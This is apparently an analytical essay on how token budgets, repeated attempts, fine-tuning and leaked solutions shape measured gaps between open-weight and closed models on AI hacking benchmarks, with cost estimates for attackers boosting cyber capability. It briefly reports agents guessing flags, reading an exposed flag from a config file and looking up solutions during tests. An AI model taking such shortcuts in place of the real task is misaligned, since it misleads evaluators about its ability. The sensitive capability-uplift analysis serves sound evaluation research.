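Evaluators used to have a decent argument for short runs, because models tended to lose track of their work or get stuck, and extra time mostly added cost. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed for the best models around November 2025.

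AISI and the AI security company Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, counting everything the model read and wrote, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the agent's record when it grew too long. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

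Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget:

success rate ≈ a + b · log₂(tokens),

where b is the number of percentage points gained each time the budget doubles. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is 4.3 doublings. Going another 4.3 doublings takes the budget to a billion tokens, which is why the last few points are so expensive. The 50-million-token runs themselves were affordable, at about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but a full evaluation needs many tasks and several runs of each.

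Newer models gained more than older ones from the same increase. The study had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and it couldn't fully separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. However, a larger follow-up, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern. It tested ten closed models on 71 CTF tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. The newer models solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. They also used fewer tokens on the CTFs, but this reduction was less consistent across the other benchmarks.

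Low limits reduce scores most on long tasks. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task takes millions. No model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 20-hour cyber range, with a budget below 30 million tokens, so none would have completed it under a cap of 2.5 million.

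### A single cap can widen or hide the gap

Suppose an open-weight and a closed model both score 30% with 2.5 million tokens. If the closed model gains 6 points per doubling and the open-weight model gains 3, their scores at 50 million tokens are 56% and 43%. An evaluator who stopped at 2.5 million would report a tie and miss a 13-point lead. (These rates are invented.)

AISI's results suggest that real gaps can behave this way. AISI estimated the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. For the best closed models, this length rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The difference between newer and older models widened as the budget grew. But all of these models were closed, so the result supports a prediction about open-weight models but doesn't measure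 the gap between them and closed ones.

The opposite error occurs when an open-weight model can do the work but needs more tokens. If it needs r times as many tokens for the same result, and both models are still improving at the same rate, then

points lost at any shared cap = b · log₂(r).

In Provos's bug-finding scaffold, GLM-5.1 used 27 million tokens per investigation, while Opus and Sonnet used about 10 million. If each doubling of the token cap adds 6 points, an open-weight model that uses 2.7 times as many tokens as a closed model would trail it by 8.6 points at every cap until the closed model stops improving. Raising the cap further would then let the open-weight model catch up.

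Which error is more likely probably depends on how hard the test is. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that larger models gain more per token on hard, long tasks and smaller models gain more on easy ones. It also estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the computing power needs about 25 times as much computing power when it runs to make up the difference. Even so, the extra computing power doesn't make every score reachable, since the more heavily trained models did better at any given budget.

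AISI checked whether the token cap affected its own comparison of open-weight and closed models. The main test gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models, so the estimated gap in months did not change. The check covered only which older closed models the open-weight models matched, so the gap in points to the best closed models could still have changed.

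A model that often reaches its token limit may not score much higher with a larger one. Model E, one of two models that Seah and colleagues tested, ran out of tokens on 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but raising the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely changed its score. It was using its tokens to repeat itself. Of all its runs, 55% contained stretches of nearly identical reasoning from one step to the next, and 29% contained the same command three or more times in a row.

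The other model, Model F, usually gave up long before the cap. It had solved over half of the InterCode-CTF tasks by 125,000 tokens and was ahead of Model E, but Model E did better in the end. Even between these two open-weight models, the choice of limit affected which one looked stronger. Some users have complained that Kimi K3 hit its token cap in official testing, and only a larger budget would show whether it was making progress or stuck in a loop.

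Seah and colleagues' result is weaker evidence about current models because they only doubled the limit, which is one step on a logarithmic scale, and because AISI had found that older models gained little from longer runs.

### Equal tokens, turns, time or money

A shared limit has to be a limit on something, and each choice suits a different kind of model.

Turns are easy to count, but limiting them penalises a model that works in small steps. Kassianik and colleagues found that most models made nearly all their Cybench solves within about 50 tool calls. DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving additional challenges after 800. A cap of 50 calls would have lowered its score a lot while barely changing the scores of most other models.

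A token limit allows for differences in step size, but long records use it up quickly because an agent normally rereads its whole record at each turn. If every turn adds m tokens, n turns use roughly m · n²/2 tokens in total. With m = 1,000, 100 turns use 5 million tokens and 200 turns use 20 million. An agent that does the same work in twice as many steps, each half as long, therefore uses about twice the tokens. Condensing the record slows this growth, so results under a token cap depend partly on how well the scaffold does that.

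Under a time limit, an open-weight model can fail because its host is slow, which shouldn't count against the model. A spending limit is closest to the constraint many attackers face, but prices change, and companies charge different amounts to run the same weights.

Kassianik and colleagues capped most attempts at $2.10 of model use, then went back through the records and counted only the successes that had cost $0.80 or less.

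| Model | Solved within $0.80 | Solved within $2.10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 55.6% | 74.4% |

The larger budget cuts GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash from 15.4 points to 7.7, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's lead over Opus from 20.5 points to about 12. The low cap therefore made DeepSeek V4 Flash look too weak relative to GPT-5.5 and too strong relative to Opus. GPT-5.5 had little left to gain from a larger budget, while Opus was expensive enough that it often used up the $0.80 before finishing.

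DeepSeek V4 Pro doesn't belong in this comparison because its attempts had a cap of only $0.75. Applying a $0.80 limit to the old records couldn't reveal any more successes, since the runs had already stopped. Comparing its headline score of 43.9% with GPT-5.5's 94% would compare budgets as well as models.

Cutting old runs short is cheaper than running the test again at each budget, but the two methods can give different results. METR (2026), a group that measures what AI agents can do, points out that an agent may work differently if it is told its budget, just as a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. Kassianik and colleagues didn't tell their agents the spending limits. Their cut-off scores are therefore a fair estimate of how such agents would do with $0.80, but an agent told its limit might have done better.

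McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a token budget on one long run with splitting it across several short ones. On Terminal-Bench, a single run of 10 million tokens solved 65.7% of the tasks on average, while ten runs of 1 million each solved 72.0%, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The benefit of splitting the budget was smaller for newer models, and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. None of these tests involved hacking. But if open-weight models resemble older closed ones in this respect, several short attempts would suit them and a single long one would suit the newest closed models, even with identical total budgets.

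### Seventy-one runs for the price of one

AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on its range would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. One Opus run costs about as much as 71 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro or just under two of GLM-5.2.

Suppose DeepSeek V4-Pro had a 5% chance of completing some attack in each run. (AISI didn't measure such a rate.) Over 71 independent runs, its chance of at least one success would be

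1 − 0.95^71 ≈ 97%.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends reporting this kind of result as the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. For a fixed price per run, that is

cost per success = cost per run / chance of success.

At a 5% success rate, DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19/0.05, or about $24, per success. Opus would cost $85 per success even if it succeeded every time. GLM-5.2 would cost $920 per success at the same 5% rate, so a low price makes up for unreliability only when it is extremely low.

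In Irregular's tests, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs on a cryptography challenge, at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a harder network attack, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs, at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Many criminals could afford either amount, even though the low success rates may look reassuring.

The 71-to-1 advantage is less certain than it appears. AISI didn't run the open-weight models on their developers' own services, so actual costs may differ. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a ratio of about 45. Kassianik and colleagues paid much more for DeepSeek V4-Pro through other hosts. Their attempts averaged $0.57 and only 21 tool calls each, almost certainly using far fewer than 100 million tokens. Long runs consist mostly of text the model has already read, and hosts discount that text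 by different amounts, which may explain much of the difference.

Studies also calculate the cost per success differently. Kassianik and colleagues report $1.16 per solved challenge for GPT-5.5 and $1.45 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but they divide the cost of three attempts at every challenge by the average number solved in one round of attempts. By Irregular's definition, the figures are about $0.39 and $0.48. A model can also have a low cost per success because it refuses most tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest reported cost, $0.42, in the run where it refused in 106 of its 117 attempts, because refusing cost almost nothing.

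Repeated runs help most when the attacker has many possible targets, can try again without consequences and can tell when an attack has worked. A well-defended live target breaks the first two of these conditions. If each failed attempt has a chance d of alerting the defenders and closing off the attack, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

With p at 5% and d at 20%, the chance of success is 21%, no matter how many more runs the attacker can afford. A model with a 60% chance per attempt would succeed 88% of the time against the same defence. In this invented example, the cheap model's success rate falls from 97% to 21%, which makes it worth paying for a more reliable model.

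Repeated attempts also don't help if the model can't do the task at all. That may be true of DeepSeek V4-Pro on AISI's range, where it got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. McFadyen and colleagues found that extra tokens had stopped helping Sonnet 4.5 there, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. Ten failed runs wouldn't prove that a model can't complete the range, though. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would fail all ten about 60% of the time, but would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 runs.

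### Five ways to spend eight GPU hours

Wei and colleagues asked what an attacker with an open-weight model could achieve on a small fixed budget, without help from experts or stronger models. They allowed eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which is now far behind the best open-weight models, so the study is mainly useful for its method.

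Wei and colleagues ran the model in the NYU CTF agent and removed the option to give up. They dropped ten unsolvable tasks from InterCode-CTF and split the rest into 54 for practice and 36 for testing. With 20 rounds per attempt, the model solved an average of 58% of the test tasks in one attempt. They then compared five ways to improve that result.

| Method | What it involves | What the budget allowed |
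|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Restart the agent with the same instructions | Up to 33 attempts of 20 rounds |
| Longer attempts | Let the agent work for more rounds before stopping | Up to 5 attempts of 50 rounds |
| Prompt refinement | Have the model study its failed run and revise the task instructions | Up to 15 attempts |
| Self-training | Train the model on its own successful practice runs | The training, then up to 3 attempts |
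| Workflow refinement | Have the model redesign its scaffold, using practice tasks to compare versions | The search, then up to 3 attempts |

Prompt refinement worked best, raising performance from 58% to above 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. Simple repetition and longer attempts also helped considerably, with diminishing returns. Going beyond 40 rounds in a single run brought no further benefit, partly because the agent often repeated the same command.

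Self-training took 7.1 of the eight hours. The model made one pass through the practice tasks, and Wei and colleagues trained it on the 33 runs that succeeded. After five rounds of training, it beat the original model on the test tasks for every number of attempts they tried. After ten rounds, it did better on its first attempt at the practice tasks but worse when it had many attempts, because its answers had become less varied. An evaluator who measured only pass@1 on the practice tasks would have preferred the ten-round version, even though it was worse at repeated attacks.

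The best method depends on whether the target can be reset. An attacker with a copy of a program can restart it after each failure, and so can use repeated attempts and prompt refinement. An attacker who gets one chance at a live system can't use either, but can make a longer attempt or prepare beforehand through self-training or a better workflow. Wei and colleagues therefore measured success on the first try for targets that can't be reset and pass@k for those that can. The largest gains came on resettable targets.

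The headline result compares a 58% baseline from one attempt with a score above 81% from up to 15 attempts, so much of the increase comes from having more chances. The comparison is a reasonable estimate of how much an attacker gains from the extra spending, but it doesn't mean that the agent became 40% better at each attempt. The test set was also small and fairly easy.

The experiment also doesn't show that open-weight models would close the gap by this much, because Wei and colleagues didn't give a closed model the same budget. Anyone with access to a closed model can also repeat attempts, extend them, refine prompts and redesign the scaffold, unless the developer intervenes. But self-training changes the model's weights, which an attacker can do freely only with an open-weight model.

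## Fine-tuning before the test

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on one kind of task. It changes the model's parameters, whereas better prompts, longer runs and repeated attempts leave them unchanged. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can fine-tune an open-weight model, but the developer of a closed model decides whether outsiders can train it at all, and on what.

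Evaluators usually test open-weight models as released. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), for example, tested twelve off-the-shelf configurations on ten CyberGym tasks. Such scores are a good guide to what people can do with a model before any further training. But further training can raise them, and one person who does it can share the improved weights with everyone else.

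Fine-tuning can raise a model's hacking score by adding skill or by reducing refusals, which only lets the model use skill it already had.

### OpenAI's attempt to improve GPT-OSS

Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS in 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that testing only the released version is a mistake because determined attackers can train it further. They therefore trained the model further themselves, acting as an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical expertise, in-domain data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

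Wallace and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. They trained GPT-OSS-120b on 264 CTF challenges, some at high-school or university level and some of unclassified difficulty. The model had a terminal, security tools and a web browser, and OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions. The researchers used Cybench to decide when to stop training and kept a separate set of professional-level challenges for the final test. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, four easy and one of medium difficulty. They compared it with OpenAI's closed o3.

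The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the confidence intervals and may have been chance. GPT-OSS had never refused these tasks, so there was nothing to gain from reducing refusals. No version of GPT-OSS beat o3 on any of the hacking tests. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on the ranges, so those runs couldn't show any gap between GPT-OSS and o3.

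Wallace and colleagues tried other methods as well. They trained GPT-OSS to imitate successful runs by a precursor of o3, and they had it propose several commands at each step and choose the best. They report that none of the additional methods gained more than four points. To estimate the effect of many more attempts, they fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where α allows for attempts that resemble each other. With α = 1 this is the ordinary formula, and with a lower α each extra attempt adds less. (If α were 0.5, 367 attempts would be worth only about 19 independent ones.) The fitted curve reached 75% on the professional challenges after an estimated 367 attempts, probably too many to go unnoticed on a live system.

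The seven-figure method achieved little, which Wallace and colleagues attribute more to GPT-OSS's general weaknesses as an agent than to missing security knowledge. The model misjudged how long commands could run, made mistakes with its tools, neglected hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively for agent work, so Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on a few hundred security puzzles didn't fix these habits. Browsing also made little difference. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

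The study was limited by its simple scaffold and by practice challenges that were strong on cryptography but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI also had a stake in the results, which contributed to its decision to release the model. It gave no rival open-weight model the same training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say it led them to underestimate the rivals in the biology half of the study. In the hacking half, they didn't run any rival open-weight models. The results are therefore decent evidence that GPT-OSS was hard to improve with this training method, but weak evidence about open-weight models in general.

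### Bigger gains from 486 runs

In two studies from August 2025, a team at Amazon and Monash University reported much larger improvements with smaller models and far simpler training. Both studies started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models and used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned 658 archived CTF challenges into working practice environments. Two larger open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempted them, sometimes with a write-up as a hint. The team kept only runs that captured the flag, took at most two per challenge and removed the hints from the records. That left 486 runs on 274 challenges.

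Their other project, Cyber-Zero, used no working environments. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 write-ups and had one copy of DeepSeek-V3 play a hacker while another simulated the computer. The second copy had access to the write-up, so it could produce plausible command outputs and occasionally offer a hint. After filtering, 9,464 simulated runs remained.

The table gives the percentage solved across 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, with a limit of 40 turns.

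| Model | As released | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 18.9 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1 | 25.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0 | 31.9 | 33.4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 37.2% in the same scaffold. Its lead over Qwen3-32B was 15.2 points with the released weights, 5.3 after fine-tuning with CTF-Dojo and 3.8 after fine-tuning with Cyber-Zero. An evaluator who tested only the released model would have reported a gap three or four times as large as the gap after training.

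Gains from CTF-Dojo averaged 9.9 points but varied widely. Qwen3-32B rose 17.6 points on the high-school challenges of InterCode-CTF but only 5.7 on the university-level NYU set. On Cybench, it went from 5.0% to 17.5%, or five more of the 40 challenges.

### Were the starting models just weaker?

Qwen3-32B had a lot of room for improvement, and some of its gain may have come from learning to behave like an agent, which GPT-OSS had already learned. SWE-agent-LM-7B, one of the models in the Cyber-Zero experiments, shows how large this effect can be. Other researchers had trained it to repair software, and it solved none of the InterCode-CTF tasks because it couldn't follow the instructions. After Zhuo and colleagues trained it, it solved 46.2%. But its parent model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, had scored 34.1% without security training and reached 47.3% with it. About three quarters of SWE-agent-LM-7B's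 46-point gain therefore came from restoring an ability that the software training had damaged.

OpenAI's failed attempt to improve GPT-OSS by imitation is the best evidence for this explanation. Like CTF-Dojo, it used a teacher model's successful runs on CTF challenges. OpenAI's teacher, a precursor of o3, was probably a better hacker than CTF-Dojo's teacher, DeepSeek-V3. If the same kind of training helped Qwen3 but not GPT-OSS, the reason is plausibly that the two models started with different abilities.

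A related possibility is that Qwen3 mainly learned the test's format, though its results with small training sets suggest otherwise. CTF-Dojo collected its runs in the same improved EnIGMA scaffold it used for testing, and Cyber-Zero wrote its simulated runs in EnIGMA's format. Claude got no such practice. But a model should be able to pick up a format from a modest number of examples, and with 100 CTF-Dojo runs, Qwen3-14B averaged 19.8%, slightly below its untrained 20.1%. It needed several hundred runs to improve.

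The quality of the runs mattered too. Training on roughly 950 simulated runs, from a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, lowered Qwen3-14B's score on InterCode-CTF by about 2 points. Training on the 486 CTF-Dojo runs, which came from real machines, raised it by 11 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies sampled the model's answers differently. The difference between simulated and real runs also can't explain the result for GPT-OSS, which practised on working challenges with real flags.

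OpenAI's choice of challenges may have been a bigger problem. GPT-OSS already did well on high-school challenges, and a model learns little from tasks it always solves. It also learns little from tasks it never or rarely solves, because reinforcement learning works by strengthening successful attempts. If a model solves a task in only 0.5% of its runs, eight runs have less than a 4% chance of including a success. He et al. describe this scarcity of successes as the main obstacle to training penetration-testing agents this way. Perhaps too few of the 264 challenges were at the right level for GPT-OSS to learn from.

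Different scoring rules make the studies harder to compare. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, whereas the Qwen3 figures are for single attempts. If training raises the chance of solving a task from 20% to 40%, the single-attempt score rises by 20 points, but the 12-attempt score rises only from 93% to nearly 100%. The effect reverses on very hard tasks, where going from 2% to 4% adds 2 points with one attempt and 17 points with 12. OpenAI's rule could therefore have hidden an improvement in reliability on the easier professional challenges, but it would have magnified one on the hardest.

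### Practice that resembles the test

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *CyberFactory* that much stronger open-weight models can improve a lot, at least when the practice closely matches the test. They gave GLM-5.2 a general written procedure for exploring code and checking evidence, and recorded its successful runs. They then used those runs to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, to reproduce known vulnerabilities. The fine-tuned model, OpenAegis, didn't get the procedure during the test.

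All four models in their comparison had the same scaffold, tools and prompts, and one hour per CyberGym task.

| Open-weight model | Tasks solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, as released | 29.6% |
| GLM-5.2, as released | 43.3% |
| Kimi K2.7, as released | 51.7% |
| OpenAegis (Qwen 3.5 after training) | 58.1% |

Training moved Qwen 3.5 from last place to first. The trained model, OpenAegis, compiled programs with memory-error checks far more often than the original and was less likely to submit five or more guesses. Yang and colleagues filtered out practice tasks that models could already solve directly, which may be an important difference from OpenAI's study.

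However, CyberGym's tasks come from two public collections of software bugs, ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, and Yang and colleagues drew some of their practice tasks from the same collections. In describing how they built the practice set, they don't mention removing CyberGym's tasks. Overlap could therefore have inflated the score, but it would have to be extensive to account for the whole rise. If the model solved every repeated task and improved on nothing else, repeats would have to make up about 40% of the test:

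share repeated = (58.1 − 29.6) / (100 − 29.6) ≈ 0.40.

Even without repeats, OpenAegis had an advantage over the other models because it had practised on the same kind of bug, in the same sort of environment and with the same method for shortening the agent's record. The one-hour limit may also have helped, since OpenAegis packed about twice as many operations into each shell command as the original Qwen 3.5 and so could do more in the time.

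Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, provide the cleanest test of how far such training carries over. They studied privilege escalation, in which someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine gains full control of it. They generated practice machines from ten families of weaknesses and checked that none contained the passwords, file paths or other details used in the 12 test scenarios. They then trained a small Qwen3 model (4 billion parameters) to imitate successful runs by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and improved it further through reinforcement learning.

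Within 20 rounds, the released model succeeded in 40.8% of test runs. That rose to 79.2% after imitation and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, so training reduced its lead from about 59 points to 7. With only five rounds, the trained small model was ahead, 78.3% to 66.7%. It had learned to work quickly, partly because the training rewarded speed.

The model failed only on a family of weaknesses that Normann and colleagues had deliberately left out of the practice. With ten runs per scenario, 93.3% is 112 successes out of 120, so it must have succeeded in all 110 runs on the other scenarios and in only two of the ten on the missing family. The test details were new, so it hadn't memorised the answers, but it was much less reliable on the kind of weakness it hadn't practised. Only one family was left out, so the exact rate means little.

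The most direct counterexample to OpenAI's result starts from the same model, GPT-OSS-120b. *Training State of the Art Vulnerability Discovery Agents through Reinforcement Learning*, from the security company depthfirst, describes training it to find flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that control money on a blockchain. The training contracts didn't overlap with the test. With eight runs per task, the trained model found more flaws than any of the frontier models in the comparison. It also improved considerably on depthfirst's private test of other kinds of software.

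But the smart-contract test counts real flaws found and doesn't penalise false alarms. The trained model reported many more flaws per task, and depthfirst acknowledges that this brings more false alarms. Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting one, as AISLE's experiments showed. So the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's result on CTF challenges. It does mean that GPT-OSS could still learn something about security, despite the training it already had.

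The studies suggest that weak agents gain a lot from learning to work as agents, and that strong ones can gain a lot from practice that resembles the test. Both advantages were smaller in OpenAI's experiment, because GPT-OSS already had agent training and the final challenges were harder than most of its practice. Nobody has tested this directly by giving GPT-OSS, a Qwen model and a GLM model the same practice tasks and final test.

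### From GLM-5 to GLM-5.1

Developers fine-tune their own open-weight models too, and they have more data and computing power than most outsiders. Z.ai's GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 share a base model with 744 billion parameters. According to Z.ai's figures, listed on AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.1* page, later training raised the CyberGym score from 48.3% to 68.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on the same list, so the base model can appear 18 points behind Opus or 2 points ahead, depending on which GLM version is tested.

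The exact gain is uncertain. AlphaNeural's *GLM 5* page lists Z.ai's original score for GLM-5 as 43.2%, from a single run on all 1,507 tasks with a limit of 250 minutes each. Z.ai later listed GLM-5 at 48.3%. Chance would rarely change a score on that many tasks by 5 points, so Z.ai probably changed something in the setup. GLM-5's score therefore rose 5 points with no new training, compared with the 20-point rise that Z.ai presents as the difference between the models.

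The rise was also unusually specific. GLM-5.1 scored 86.2% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 86.0% for GLM-5. In software engineering, it gained 3.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the independent Terminus 2 scaffold. Training for long tasks may explain part of this. In *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai describes GLM-5 as running out of ideas early and GLM-5.1 as continuing to improve over hundreds of rounds, which would help in a 250-minute test. Practice on tasks like CyberGym's may also have contributed. NVIDIA lists the model's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

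If endurance is the main reason, the gain should shrink under a tighter limit. There is a hint of this in Yang and colleagues' one-hour test, where GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, solved only 43.3%, although the scaffold also differed.

The public weights now include the results of Z.ai's later training, and others can build on them. The company has also released slime, the reinforcement learning software it used. *GLM-5* (2026), the model's technical report, explains that slime separates generating practice runs from the training itself, which makes the process more efficient. Outsiders still lack Z.ai's data and its supply of chips.

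### Training a planner for a closed model

Outsiders can't retrain GPT-5.5, but they can train another model to direct it. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) trained an open-weight Qwen model on 260 CyberGym tasks and kept 200 others for testing. This planner writes a short strategy describing where to look and what to try, and a separate model carries it out. After a failed attempt, the planner reads the results and revises the strategy, for up to eight attempts in all.

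The planner improved all three models that carried out its strategies, without changing their weights. GPT-5.5 scored 84.5% with the trained planner, up from 77.0% when it revised its approach over successive attempts without one. The closed GPT-5.4 mini rose from 45.0% to 60.0%, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 from 58.5% to 71.0%. GLM-5.1's lead over GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 13.5 points to 11. An evaluator who gave the planner only to GLM-5.1, on the grounds that closed models can't be trained, would have reported a lead of 26 points.

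Access to the weights is still an advantage. Someone who uses GPT-5.5 this way depends on OpenAI continuing to answer requests, and a planner can only give the model skills that instructions can convey. But closed models can also get some of what people call fine-tuning gains, including better strategies and habits. The 260 practice tasks came from the same benchmark as the 200 test tasks, so Du and colleagues' gains may not carry over fully to other kinds of hacking.

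### Released weights or modified weights?

The case for testing modified weights is that attackers can modify them. The model that depthfirst trained to find flaws was still GPT-OSS, and depthfirst could train it because the developer had released the weights. If a test is meant to inform decisions about releasing weights, leaving out fine-tuning ignores the main way open-weight models differ from closed ones.

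However, a score after fine-tuning depends heavily on the evaluator's data, methods and luck, and a poor attempt can be mistaken for a limit of the model. A released model is at least the same for everyone who tests it. Fine-tuning also has no natural stopping point. With enough data and computing power, it becomes the development of a new model, as with GLM-5.1, which got its own name and its own place in the rankings.

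Both scores are useful if the evaluator reports them separately. The released model's score describes what most users have now, while the modified model's score estimates what a particular attacker could have after a given amount of work. The evaluator therefore has to report that amount with the score.

A fair training allowance would give each leading open-weight model the same computing budget, the same practice tasks and the same choice of teacher models. The practice and test tasks should come from different sources, so that the training can't simply prepare the models for one benchmark. Larger models need more computing to train, and one recipe may suit some models better than others, so equal budgets alone aren't quite enough. Evaluators could therefore let a team choose the recipe for each model within the budget, using only the practice tasks to decide.

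If evaluators want to compare what attackers could do with each model, they should give the closed model whatever outsiders can train around it, such as a planner, at the same cost as fine-tuning the open-weight model. If they want to compare the underlying models, the closed model's developer would have to give it equivalent security training or let the evaluators do so.

Wei and colleagues ran their self-training experiment within eight hours on one H100 chip for less than $36, which almost any attacker could afford. Normann and colleagues estimate that their two-stage training would become cheaper than paying for Claude Opus 4.7 after about 700 successful escalations, so a small criminal group or a university laboratory could afford it.

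CyberFactory used 256 chips. Renting them at Wei and colleagues' maximum price of $4.50 per chip-hour would cost about $28,000 a day. Collecting the practice runs would cost extra. Yang and colleagues don't say how long the training took. A well-funded criminal group could pay for several days, but it would also need people who knew how to do the training. A budget of $1 million, the smallest seven-figure sum, would rent the same chips for about 36 days. Few besides governments and large companies could realistically spend that much.

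Two fine-tuning budgets would cover most of this range: about $100 for a lone attacker and about $100,000 for an organised group. Fine-tuning five open-weight models at the larger budget would cost half a million dollars before any testing, which a government institute could afford but most academic teams could not. OpenAI, which had a seven-figure budget for one model, said it lacked the capacity to train all the others in its comparison.

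## Published solutions in training data and on the web

Training can also raise a model's score without making it better at hacking if the training data includes write-ups of the test's challenges. Remembering a write-up is one of four ways to get a flag without carrying out the intended attack.

### Four shortcuts to a flag

A model can recall a flag if the flag, or enough of a write-up to reconstruct it, was in its training data. Leading developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether open-weight or closed models were trained on more solutions. But estimates of the gap in months are biased, because they compare an open-weight model with an older closed one. If a competition takes place in March and players post their solutions in April, a closed model released in February can't have been trained on them, but an open-weight model released in August may have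 been. Recall would then make the open-weight model appear fewer months behind than it is.

Lookup happens when the agent finds a solution online during the test. This takes some skill with tools, so it should favor the better agents, which have mostly been closed models.

A flag can also be exposed, meaning the agent comes across it in the test environment without exploiting anything. CAISI discovered that agents had found one Cybench flag in a configuration file that was accidentally accessible to them. Exposure probably helps weaker models more, since a strong model would have solved many of the challenges anyway.

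Guessing flags hardly affects the scores of open-weight or closed models. In CAISI's Cybench logs, all 14 models tried to guess a flag at least once, and some did so in most of their attempts at certain tasks, but no guess was right.

A shortcut raises the score only on challenges that the model would otherwise have failed. If a model solves a share h of the challenges honestly, and a shortcut works on a share q of the rest, then

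inflation = q · (1 − h).

In a hypothetical example, a closed model solves 70% of tasks without shortcuts and an open-weight model solves 40%. If shortcuts let each model solve a tenth of its remaining tasks, the closed model gains 3 points and the open-weight model gains 6, so the measured gap narrows from 30 points to 27. If the closed model is better at searching and finds shortcuts for 30% of its remaining tasks, it gains 9 points while the open-weight model still gains 6, and the gap widens to 33. Whether shortcuts narrow or widen the measured gap therefore depends on which shortcut is most common.

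### Old challenges and live competitions

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) compared agents' results on old and new challenges. They entered the agents in five online competitions in 2025, before anyone had published solutions. All the agents shared one team account to avoid filling the scoreboard with extra teams. Software between the agents and the competition kept each agent's progress separate and passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge.

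The same agents also attempted 180 NYU CTF Bench challenges from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. Three closed models each ran in both EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, with three attempts at each challenge and a limit of about $3 per attempt. On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the live ones.

| Model | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.9% | 7.1% |
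| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.1% |

According to the developers, the models' training data ends between April 2024 and early 2025, so all three could have seen solutions to the old challenges. But the live challenges may have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked this using difficulty weights from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, and found the old and live challenges broadly comparable. Each weight covers a whole competition, however, so it is a crude guide to individual challenges. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of difficulty and contamination.

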